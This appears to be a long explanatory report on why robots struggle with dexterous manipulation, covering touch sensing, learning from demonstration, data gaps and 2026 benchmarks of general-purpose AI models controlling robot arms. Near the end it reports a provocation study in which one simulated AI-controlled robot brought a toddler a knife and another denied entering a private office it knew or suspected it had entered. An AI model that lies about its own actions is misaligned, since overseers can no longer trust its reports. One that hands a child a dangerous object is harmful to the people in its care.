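To put the plug into the socket, the robot first finds both in its camera images and works out which way up each one is. Glare from the metal and the dark inside of the socket make this harder. The socket is only about half a millimetre wider than the plug, so a slightly misaligned camera can make the robot miss.

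Reaching also introduces error. If the shoulder joint of a 70-centimetre arm is off by a tenth of a degree, the hand ends up 1.2 millimetres from its target, which is already more than the socket allows. Factory arms can repeat a movement to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, but that only helps if the socket is always in the same place.

Next the fingers close on the plug. One usually touches it first and may push it away or turn it. Once both have closed, they hide most of the plug from the camera, so the robot may not detect that it is holding the plug at an angle. The plug can also swivel or slide back between the fingers when it later meets resistance.

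The final adjustment is the hardest part to do by sight. A plug caught on the rim looks almost the same as one that has started to go in, but the robot has to move the first slightly sideways and push the second. In *SimpleTouch*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give robots touch because two states can look alike and still require different actions. A tilted plug can also jam, and pushing harder only wedges it tighter.

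Bohg's *Robotic Manipulation and the Sense of Touch* describes a simulation in which a robot arm learned to put a peg into a hole in a box that moved between attempts. With force readings alone, the arm succeeded 1% of the time because it couldn't find the box. With camera images alone, it found the box but struggled to line up the peg, and it succeeded 49% of the time. With both, it succeeded 77% of the time.

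Robots can already plug in some connectors. *Robots With a Human Touch*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a robot that, more than ten years ago, picked up a dangling USB cable, felt the plug's shape and logo to work out how it was holding it, and wriggled it into the socket. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that a robot more recently inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. Those sockets were easy to reach, but as of February 2026 no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where there is little room for a hand and the case blocks the view.

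### Forces at the point of contact

A fingertip feels no force from a table until it touches the surface. The force then rises with each extra fraction of a millimetre the finger presses down, and between stiff parts it rises very fast. If a robot's arm, plug and socket together have a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, aiming half a millimetre too deep produces a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object. Contact also immediately limits the hand's movement, because it can now only slide along the surface or lift off.

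Engineers have had a remedy for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and shock absorber were attached to it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) illustrates this with a robot writing on a whiteboard. The spring is soft towards the board, so that the pen doesn't get crushed, and stiff along the board, so that the letters come out straight. If the soft spring has a stiffness of half a newton per millimetre, the half-millimetre error produces a force of a quarter of a newton instead of 50 newtons.

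But somebody has to know beforehand which directions should be soft, and that depends on the robot, the surroundings and the task. Most newer robots learn which positions to move to and regulate force only indirectly. Many of them manage by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do quite precisely by going very slowly. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, moves quickly across a floor but very slowly when it grasps a car part.

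Moving slowly helps less with a stuck valve. Friction holds the handle still until the turning force passes some threshold, and then the handle takes much less force to turn. A plumber feels the handle loosen and eases off. A robot that keeps pushing as hard as before may snap the stem or drive its hand into the next pipe.

Friction also determines whether a robot can keep hold of an object. A surface can resist sliding only up to a limit:

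sideways force ≤ *μ* × grip force,

where *μ*, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two materials and on what lies between them. Two fingers that hold a glass from the sides share its weight *W*, so each has to press with at least *W*/(2*μ*). A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, as it might be for dry rubber pads, each finger must press with 3 newtons. If soapy water lowers *μ* to 0.1, each must press with 15. Swinging the glass across the kitchen raises the figure again.

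The robot can't see the friction coefficient *μ*, and it can't just squeeze as hard as possible either. If a full plastic cup of the same weight buckles at 10 newtons, no two-finger squeeze will hold it once it is soapy, and the robot has to support it from below. *Giving Robots a Sense of Touch*, in Tech Briefs, points out that robots without touch usually grip too hard and move cautiously. That works for a tin of beans, but for the restaurant dishwasher's heap of wet glasses, the range of grip force between dropping and breaking is narrow and differs from one glass to the next.

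### Cloth, cables and food

Six numbers describe a rigid object's placement, three for its position and three for its orientation. Describing a towel takes thousands, because every part of it can bend separately. A cable twists and sags, so the plug on its end may swing away when the robot moves its hand. Food varies from piece to piece, so a robot may crush a tomato before it can tell how firm it is.

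Soft objects yield, so handling them takes less precision. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who sets public challenges for household robots, observed in 2025 that folding a towel needs a precision of only one to three centimetres and a gripper that opens and closes. The hard part is keeping track of the cloth, whereas with a metal connector it is getting the last half-millimetre right. Some objects present both difficulties. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* (2026), Holson's hardest new tasks include putting a cover on a duvet, for which he allows a robot 46 minutes, ten times as long as he took himself.

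Some of this difficulty disappears in a structured setting. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and Rivière and Denain report that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. The claim covers only one product on a production line, but it is evidence against treating floppy cables as a permanent obstacle.

### Human hands and robot hands

The gripping surfaces of a human hand have about 17,000 touch receptors of four kinds, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Merkel endings respond to steady pressure and Ruffini endings to stretching of the skin. Meissner corpuscles, packed about 140 to the square centimetre in the fingertips, detect small changes in the skin as an object starts to slip. Pacinian corpuscles detect vibration at up to at least 500 cycles a second, which lets a person feel through a screwdriver that the blade has jumped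 out of the screw's slot.

These signals let people correct their grip without thinking about it. Khamis (2023) argues in *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult* that in simple tasks, people need little vision once their fingers touch the object, and rely on touch from then on. She has a commercial interest in this claim because she co-founded a company that sells touch sensors, but people can button a shirt in the dark, so it is at least roughly right.

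The human hand can move in 27 independent ways. Most robots use either suction cups or two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. One German manufacturer, Schunk, sells over 1,000 varieties of the two-fingered kind. Hands with jointed fingers exist, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that nobody has made one with the strength and working life that industry needs. An industrial gripper that closes every five seconds for 20 hours a day closes more than five million times a year. Researchers can build the four-fingered LEAP Hand, which has no touch sensors, for about $2,000, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which resembles a human hand much more closely, costs around $100,000.

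Touch sensors have improved a lot, though unevenly. One well-known research hand, from Barrett Technology, had 24 touch-sensitive pads in each of its four fingers, or 96 in total, compared with 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand. GelSight, the sensor used in the old USB experiment, has a small camera behind a soft rubber pad that records how the pad deforms, in enough detail to show the hairs and wrinkles on someone's skin. A fingertip version sells for roughly $500. It may well match a human fingertip in fine detail, but it senses contact only on its small pad, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second can't measure vibrations above 15 cycles a second.

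Sources disagree somewhat about why so few working robots have a sense of touch. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, blame the hardware, which is fragile and needs calibration and maintenance. Tech Briefs blames the difficulty of interpreting the signals and says that capable sensors have existed in laboratories for decades. Both can be true. Rubber pads that wear out are only a nuisance in a laboratory, but in a warehouse they are a serious expense, which a company has little reason to accept until its software makes good use of the readings.

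### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoids since the 1990s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued against the plan of humanoid makers such as Figure and Tesla to train robots on videos of people doing chores. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

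The plan copies three earlier successes, in which neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge collections of examples. Brooks argues that all three relied on earlier work by people. For instance, telephone engineers had already found out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and image-labelling networks are partly modelled on the visual system of animals. People had also long recorded speech, pictures and writing for others to use. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. A film of a hand opening a jar shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

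Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show how much touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails to pick up several matches, drops one, fumbles with another, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. He says robot policies react only to the latest sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to modify it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he forecasts that the dexterity of deployed robots will stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped for 2040 at the latest.

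The match videos support Brooks less than they seem to. The woman did light the match, though losing the feeling in her fingertips slowed her down and led to several failed attempts. A robot that works all night may have time for such delays and failures. However, she could still feel the rest of her hand, and she had learned to handle matches with her sense of touch intact. The argument from history is also weaker than it looks, because experts have already been wrong once about which data a machine can do without. Brooks acknowledges that language models succeeded without any of the experience of the physical world that researchers, himself included, had thought they would need.

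### Robots that manage without touch, and robots that don't

The best reply to Brooks came from a test Holson designed. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges, several chosen because he thought they would require force sensing or better hands. Brooks had quoted Holson's list of current robots' weaknesses with full approval. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the challenges within months. The company's robots, which had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors, turned a key in a lock, spread peanut butter on bread and washed a greasy pan. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

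According to Holson, a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can to some extent detect forces. The rubber on the fingers bends when they grip something, and the bread squashes when the knife presses on it. This removes one step from Brooks's argument, because video can contain information about force if the camera is close enough and something in view is soft. A camera would help less with a key deep in a pocket or a nut behind a boiler, where it can't capture anything useful.

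In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% for its robots. It didn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve, and the robot needed a tool to peel an orange. Holson thinks a different table, different lighting or a different sock might have made the robots fail. He still cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, and describes their present dexterity as that of a three-year-old with a computer's patience.

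Two experiments from late 2026 compare the same kind of robot with and without touch. *SimpleTouch*, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's mapping company, added touch to one of Physical Intelligence's policies and trained each version on 50 demonstrations per task. Average success over four real-world tasks rose from 37.5% to 71.3%. Success at plugging in a USB connector rose from 10% to 30%, which could be luck because it means six successes instead of two in 20 attempts. The averages rest on 80 attempts each, and the gap between them is too large to be luck.

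The follow-up, *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), bears more directly on Brooks's argument. Yang, Wang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that received touch readings as well as camera images. They then trained a "student" on the same camera images but without touch readings, and corrected it whenever its movements differed from the teacher's. On four real tasks, the ordinary vision-only policy succeeded 50% of the time, the teacher 76%, and the student 72.5%.

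So the student got most of the benefit of touch without having any sensors. If that holds up elsewhere, companies could keep the fragile sensors in the training laboratory and send out robots with plain rubber fingers. The result also supports Brooks's point about the data, since the student improved because somebody had recorded touch during the demonstrations, and films of people doing chores don't record touch. The two experiments don't show whether a vision-only robot would catch up if it saw many more than 50 demonstrations. Holson's impression from Physical Intelligence was that more demonstrations had been enough, even for the key.

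Figure, one of the two companies Brooks had criticised by name, has since added touch sensing. Its *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes cameras in the palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. In the company's videos, the robot unscrews a bottle cap, picks a single pill out of a box and pushes five millilitres from a syringe. Figure gives no success rates. Still, the change suggests that its engineers found cameras on the head insufficient. They added the new sensors within a few months, which is some evidence against a forecast that runs to 2036.

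Other specialists are divided about what is missing. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that no useful humanoid will rely on position control alone. Russ Tedrake of MIT thinks the hardware is already good enough, because a robot becomes "incredibly capable" when a person operates it by remote control. This is a strong argument against blaming the hands, since the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. But the operator has spent a lifetime learning how objects behave, and can guess forces that a camera doesn't show.

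### Twenty steps in a row

Most paid work involves many such acts in a row, so small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one failure ruins the whole attempt. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will finish 82%. To finish 99% of its attempts, it can fail only about once in every 2,000 steps.

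People don't work to that standard. They drop things and pick them up again. If a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failures, the step ends well with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Over 20 steps, repairs have a large effect:

| Share of failures repaired | Attempts finished, 95% per step | Attempts finished, 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
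| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |

A robot that fails one step in 20 but repairs 80% of its failures completes as many steps as one that fails one step in 100 and repairs none. To reach 80%, it has to be good at both noticing failures and fixing them. If it notices 90% of its failures and fixes 90% of those, it repairs 81%.

Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers recognising that something has gone wrong, and then working out what to do, the hardest part of handling objects. Touch helps with this even when a robot could manage the movement without it. A person can feel whether a plug has clicked into place. A plug that is one millimetre short of fully in looks finished, so a robot without touch goes on to the next step and leaves the fault uncorrected.

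The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. In a video, Figure's humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a sequence of 61 actions without human help. A robot that couldn't correct its mistakes would complete such a sequence about 4% of the time if it had a 95% chance of success at each action, and about 54% of the time if it had a 99% chance. Either Figure's robot is very reliable at each action, or it recovers from mistakes, as the company says it does, or the video shows one of its better attempts.

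The formula overestimates a robot's success in a real kitchen because it treats failures as independent. If a robot misses a glass because it has misjudged where the glass is, it will probably miss again unless it looks from another angle. Repairs also take time, and some failures can't be repaired. A packing robot can pick up a paperback it has dropped, but it can't fix a broken egg. A robot working on a boiler makes its next attempt harder if it rounds off the head of a rusted screw, and if it cracks the gas valve, it has to stop and call a person.

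## How robots learn, and what general-purpose models have changed

Most newer robots learn from examples, because nobody can write a rule for every way a sock can lie in a basket or a plug can catch on a rim. Until recently, those examples were nearly always recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control. In 2026, a few general-purpose AI models controlled a robot arm without any recordings of the task, which has changed the argument about how much data robots need.

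### Learning from demonstration

Suppose a restaurant wants a robot to load plates into a dishwasher rack. An operator moves a pair of lightweight arms, and the robot's arms copy every movement. Fifty times a second, a computer stores the camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and the movement the operator makes next. If the operator repeats a one-minute job 50 times, with the plates in different places each time, the computer has 150,000 examples of what the robot sensed and how a competent person responded.

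A neural network learns from these examples to predict the operator's movements from the images and joint angles. Whenever a prediction differs from what the operator did, the training software adjusts the network slightly. The trained network, called the robot policy, then controls the robot without the operator. It takes in the current images, outputs a short burst of movement, and repeats the process with new images.

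Competent operators seldom make serious mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot's hand ends up two centimetres to the left of anywhere the operator put it, the images don't quite match any example. The next prediction is therefore worse and may move the hand even further from the recorded positions. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes this growing drift as a classic bottleneck for robots that imitate people.

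Drift gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose that at each step a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the situations covered by its training data. If it always recovered immediately, it would spend an average of 0.2 steps off course in a 200-step task. If it never recovered, it would spend about 19. Doubling the task to 400 steps would raise that to about 70, because the robot would stay off course for longer after an early mistake. Engineers reduce the problem by having operators start demonstrations from awkward positions, or take over when the robot goes wrong and record the correction.

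*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teaching a physical two-armed robot new tasks in this way. Collecting 50 demonstrations and training on them took four to five hours per task, and the best of three policies then succeeded 56% of the time. The extra training also reduced success on tasks the policy had already mastered to 43%. Five hours is short compared with an apprenticeship, but it covers only one task, and a home or a building site contains hundreds.

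### The Physical Intelligence models

A policy trained on one chore does not help with the next. Vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are an attempt to solve this problem. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from the web what a mug looks like and what "behind the toaster" means. They then train it on recordings from many tasks and several kinds of robot, hoping that it will need fewer recordings to learn a new chore.

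Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots completed 11 of Holson's household challenges, announced its first such model, π0, in October 2024. One part of the model processes the images and the instruction. A smaller part, called the action expert, starts with random movements and refines them in ten rounds into a smooth sequence of the robot's next 50 movements. The company trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of recordings, covering 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups, and then trained it further on particular chores such as folding laundry.

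Its successor, π0.5, followed in April 2025 and was meant to work in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes, recordings of other robots, and labelled pictures from the web. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the model first generates a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for that step. Physical Intelligence found that the model performed better in an unfamiliar home when its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself.

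In November 2025 the company added practice to its training. A robot first learned a chore from demonstrations, then attempted it many times while a person stood by to take over when it got stuck. A second network learned to estimate from the images how far the robot was from finishing. The training software marked a movement as good if it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, and as bad otherwise. The policy then trained on all the marked recordings, and at work it was prompted to produce good movements. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and the company says the method more than doubled the work its robots did per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

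Practice addresses drift directly because the robot collects examples of the situations its own errors lead to. The result also fits Narayanan's view that machines get good at whatever they can practise with fast, accurate feedback. However, feedback on a physical robot is slow, and a robot that practises on wet glasses will break some. Chen and colleagues add that someone has to define success for each task, which is often difficult, and that practising one skill tends to weaken others.

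### The 100,000-year data gap

All these robots learned from far less data than language models do. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortfall the "100,000-year data gap". He estimated how much text is available to train language models and calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read it.

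The figure is about right. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. Developers count text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

The recordings behind π0, by contrast, would take a little over a year to watch. Collecting more by remote control is slow because, as Goldberg points out, eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. Ten thousand operators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 44 years to record a hundred thousand years (876 million hours) of data.

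Goldberg doubts that other sources can make up for the shortage of robot training data. Videos of people don't give the exact movements, because three-dimensional motion is hard to recover from a flat picture. Simulation has worked well for running and acrobatics but not, in his view, for useful work with the hands. He concludes that humanoid surgeons and butlers won't arrive within ten years and considers jobs in the trades "very safe".

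Goldberg thinks companies could narrow the data gap by using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while the robots work. Waymo does this with its cars, and so does Ambi Robotics, a maker of parcel-sorting robots that he co-founded. A large fleet could collect data quickly, since a million robots working 20 hours a day would record 876 million hours in 44 days. But a million parcel sorters would mostly record parcels, which would be of little use to a robot repairing a boiler.

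The more doubtful part of the argument is its assumption that robots must gather physical data on the scale of text. Goldberg thinks they will need even more, because movement is more complex than language. But an hour of reading is not really comparable to an hour of movement, since the reading contains about 19,000 tokens and the movement, recorded 50 times a second, contains 180,000 sets of images and joint angles, most of them almost identical to the set before. People also don't need 100,000 years of either. A teenager can write well after a few thousand hours of reading, so the figure may be large more because language models learn inefficiently than because there is so much to learn.

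Moravec would reply that evolution gave people a head start with movement. Robots might get a head start too, if knowledge from text, pictures and video carries over to physical work. Chen and colleagues found that some of it does. Their system watched one video of a person doing a new task, took an average of 29 seconds to prepare, and then succeeded in 62% of attempts on a physical robot. The best policy given only a written instruction succeeded in about 17%. The new video showed the system what to do, but the system had already learned a lot about how to move by training on 193,462 robot recordings from 229 tasks, plus 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings.

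### General-purpose models at the controls, in simulation

General-purpose models are a harder test of Goldberg's assumption, because their makers didn't build them for robots. (OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, which may include some robot recordings.) In July 2026 the results still seemed to support him. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a range of language models steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none.

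Then in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn the model received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and the number of steps left. It replied with a target, for example that the right gripper should move five centimetres down and close. Ordinary geometry software worked out the joint angles, and the next message reported how far the gripper had ended up from the target. The model received no depth measurements or demonstrations, and it could take up to 100 turns.

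Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts and came first, ahead of 40 policies trained for robots. The best of those averaged 19.3%, and π0.5 averaged 6.9%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% using the same software, so this ability is recent and most general-purpose models probably lack it. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it also received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it.

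The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Simulated RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra did well when the hard part of a task was understanding the request, and badly when it was precise or coordinated movement. In the tower task, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. On the precision tasks, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20% for GalaxeaVLA, a trained policy.

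Giving Astra a demonstration, the usual remedy for a robot's failures, lowered its success rate. On 340 matched attempts, it succeeded 22.9% of the time with no demonstration, 17.9% after seeing pictures and gripper positions from one successful attempt, and 12.9% after reading a description of one. Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout. Or the demonstration may not have helped because Astra already understood the task but couldn't carry it out accurately enough.

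Astra handled disturbances surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues took eight object-lifting scenes it had already solved and secretly shifted every movement by about ten centimetres in a random direction. It still succeeded in three. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it identified that it had forward and back the wrong way round. Eight scenes are too few for precise rates, but a policy that only imitates would probably have drifted off course in most of them.

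Goldberg's assumption looks too strong. Astra did better without demonstrations than π0.5 did after training on thousands of hours of them, so robots evidently don't need physical data on the scale of text to perform as well as they do in 2026. But they still perform poorly, and worst on the tasks most like a plumber's. Text and pictures seem to provide most of the knowledge of what to do, but much less of how to handle objects once the robot touches them.

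### Gains from better control software

Much of Astra's weakness came from the software that connected it to the robot. Within weeks, several groups got far better results in simulation with the same model.

In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) let Astra write short programs instead of naming one target at a time. A program could approach an object, close the gripper, check the result and try again without consulting the model at each step. The programs used a small library of movement functions that the researchers had written by hand. Writing programs raised Astra's average on RoboDojo to 51.6%, which partly supports Goldberg's earlier argument that conventional engineering still had a lot to offer.

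*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the software one at a time on 20 tasks from another simulated benchmark, RoboLab, with three attempts at each. Sharper camera images raised the success rate from 65% to 83%, while removing the wrist camera cut it from 65% to 30%. Letting the model issue a few movements together brought it to 90%, but written plans and a list of reminders about past mistakes lowered it slightly. On all 120 RoboLab tasks, the finished system succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 57.1% for the best earlier system. The researchers had tuned the software on some of those tasks, so the margin may be slightly inflated.

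The most useful finding is that Astra apparently missed grasps because it could not see exactly where objects were. When asked to estimate an object's position, it made errors about as large as the distance by which its gripper missed. Better images or better vision could reduce these errors without any new recordings of robots.

A third approach combines the two kinds of model. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or corrected them. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 48% of 50 attempts, while Astra alone succeeded in 26%. Published results for π0.5 alone imply a success rate of about 16%. Astra changed only about one step in seven, so a few well-chosen corrections raised the success rate substantially. On simple pick-and-place tasks from RoboLab, however, Astra alone succeeded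 in 49 of 50 attempts, slightly better than with π0.5's help.

The trained policy, π0.5, mattered more when the robot had jointed hands instead of simple grippers. On ten simulated tasks, such as hanging up a mug, Astra alone scored 17 out of 100, π0.5 alone scored 44, and the two together scored 62. The scores included partial credit for progress. π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

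### Where the failures come from

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of benchmarks that includes 182 simulated manipulation tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most manipulation tasks, at 47.8%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 44.0% and Astra at 41.8%. Each model had one attempt per task, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat test. Astra completed 80.3% of the arena's planning tasks, in which the model chooses from ready-made operations. Its lower score on manipulation again suggests that the physical part of a task is harder for it than deciding what to do.

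Du and colleagues examined individual movements in Astra's attempts at 12 benchmarks, some simulated and some on physical robots. They required the model to state the purpose of each movement. A second copy of Astra judged from the images whether the movement had achieved its purpose and, if not, why. Its judgements agreed closely with people's on a test set of 400 movements.

Failed grasps were the most common problem overall. In tasks with tight tolerances, such as fitting one part into another, poor alignment caused most failures. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for only 0.2%. That figure slightly understates such errors, because the judge compared each movement with Astra's stated purpose. If the stated purpose was to pick up the wrong cup, doing so would not count as a wrong choice. Huang and colleagues did find mistakes of this kind. For example, one model placed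 an object on the outer part of a sink unit instead of in the basin.

Astra often recovered from its failures. At least one movement failed in 49.8% of successful attempts, and Astra corrected 57.7% of its failed movements by the end of the attempt. Misalignments were harder to correct than failed grasps. Attempts with one or two failed movements succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 75% for those with none. A robot that has only learned to imitate successful demonstrations rarely recovers this well, and recovery matters a great deal in jobs with many steps.

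Poor perception can also make a robot dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written test. When controlling the robot, however, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, the larger Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would fail in a home. But an employer or parent who judged such a robot by its model's conversation would overestimate its safety.

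### The same models on physical robots

Simulated arms don't sag, overheat or break. When Zhang and colleagues moved Astra to real arms, it repeatedly sent unsafe movement commands and damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt, but they stopped the tests before completing the benchmark.

Other groups limited how far an arm could move at once and had more success. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. Its title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. In the study, nine models controlled a two-armed robot in six tasks, including stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt.

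The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. These scores include credit for partial progress, and complete success was fairly rare. The main exception was stacking bowls, which each of the five stronger models did in at least 70% of attempts. The rim of a bowl is so thin that the gripper's reading is the same whether it has caught the rim or closed on nothing. The stronger models checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding. The models stood a bottle upright in only six of 180 attempts, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach.

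Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. This trend is based on a handful of models over four months, and it can't last, since one more doubling would take the score to 97%. It does show that the failure of a model released in July was a poor guide to what October's models could do. According to Leet and colleagues, most attempts by the weaker models ended because they ran out of their 40 allowed actions, so a larger allowance would almost certainly have raised the scores.

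Two smaller tests on physical arms gave better results. Wu and colleagues report 15 successes in 20 attempts across four tasks. Leet and colleagues cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could also write programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembly and folding a towel, but it could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Each team chose its own tasks, so these success rates don't predict how a robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

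Legged robots show a similar split between software and movement. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees who weren't robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. In a second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. On the four tasks that everyone completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than ten.

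Those four tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the robot dog's camera. Opus 4.7 failed at the fetching itself because its program could get the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the nudges needed to bring the ball back. People could do this with a hand-held controller after some practice, but neither team managed to write a program that could. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. The result is probably more worrying for people who set up robots than for people who do physical work such as dog-walking.

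### The time and money each movement takes

A trained policy can send a robot dozens of commands a second, but a large general-purpose model often takes many seconds to produce each one. Simulators hide this delay by pausing until the model responds. In one of the Galbot Team's simulated walking tests, 30 seconds of movement required 250 requests to Astra. Each request took an average of 40 seconds, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. Astra did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts.

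The model's reasoning also costs money. In the team's RoboDojo tests, Astra used an average of 23 million tokens per attempt when it worked alone and 12 million when it supervised π0.5. Letting the model write programs saves more. On other simulated tasks, Si and colleagues cut the computing cost of a solved task from $1.63 to $0.74 this way, because the model didn't have to read new images after every movement.

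On physical arms, Leet and colleagues measured the time and cost of each completed subtask, such as getting one object into the safe, including the cost of failed attempts. The fastest version of Astra completed one every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38, or about $5.50 an hour. Gemini 4 Argon, the top scorer, took more than eight minutes. It sometimes took so long to respond with an arm stretched out that the motors overheated and ended the attempt.

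These figures are improving quickly. The lowest cost per subtask fell by a factor of six in two months, and the highest speed rose more than fourfold. An arm bolted to a bench can wait between commands because a bowl stays where it is, but a walking robot would fall over. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a four-legged robot's joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, and the models they tested could produce 0.2 to 0.4. For now, a general-purpose model can direct such a robot to a destination, but it needs a fast, specialised policy to move the legs, and somebody still has to train that policy on recordings or in a simulator.

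## Simulation in place of physical trials

A simulator is a program that calculates how objects would move. A robot can practise in one without breaking real objects, and the scene resets instantly. Engineers also use simulators to test how cars would crash and wings would bend before anyone builds them. If simulators were perfect, robots would need few recordings and products would need few prototypes, so both the skill argument and the feedback argument would be much weaker.

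### What a simulator computes

A robot simulator divides time into short steps, often two thousandths of a second long. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, a guide to one such program, describes a typical step. The program calculates each object's acceleration, updates the speeds, corrects them wherever objects touch, and then moves everything to its new position. If a mug starts to fall, the first step adds about two centimetres a second to its speed and lowers it by 0.04 millimetres.

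The accelerations come from Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, applied to all the joints and objects together. MuJoCo's *Computation*, part of the manual for a widely used simulator, writes it as

*M* *a* + *c* = *τ* + *J*ᵀ*f*.

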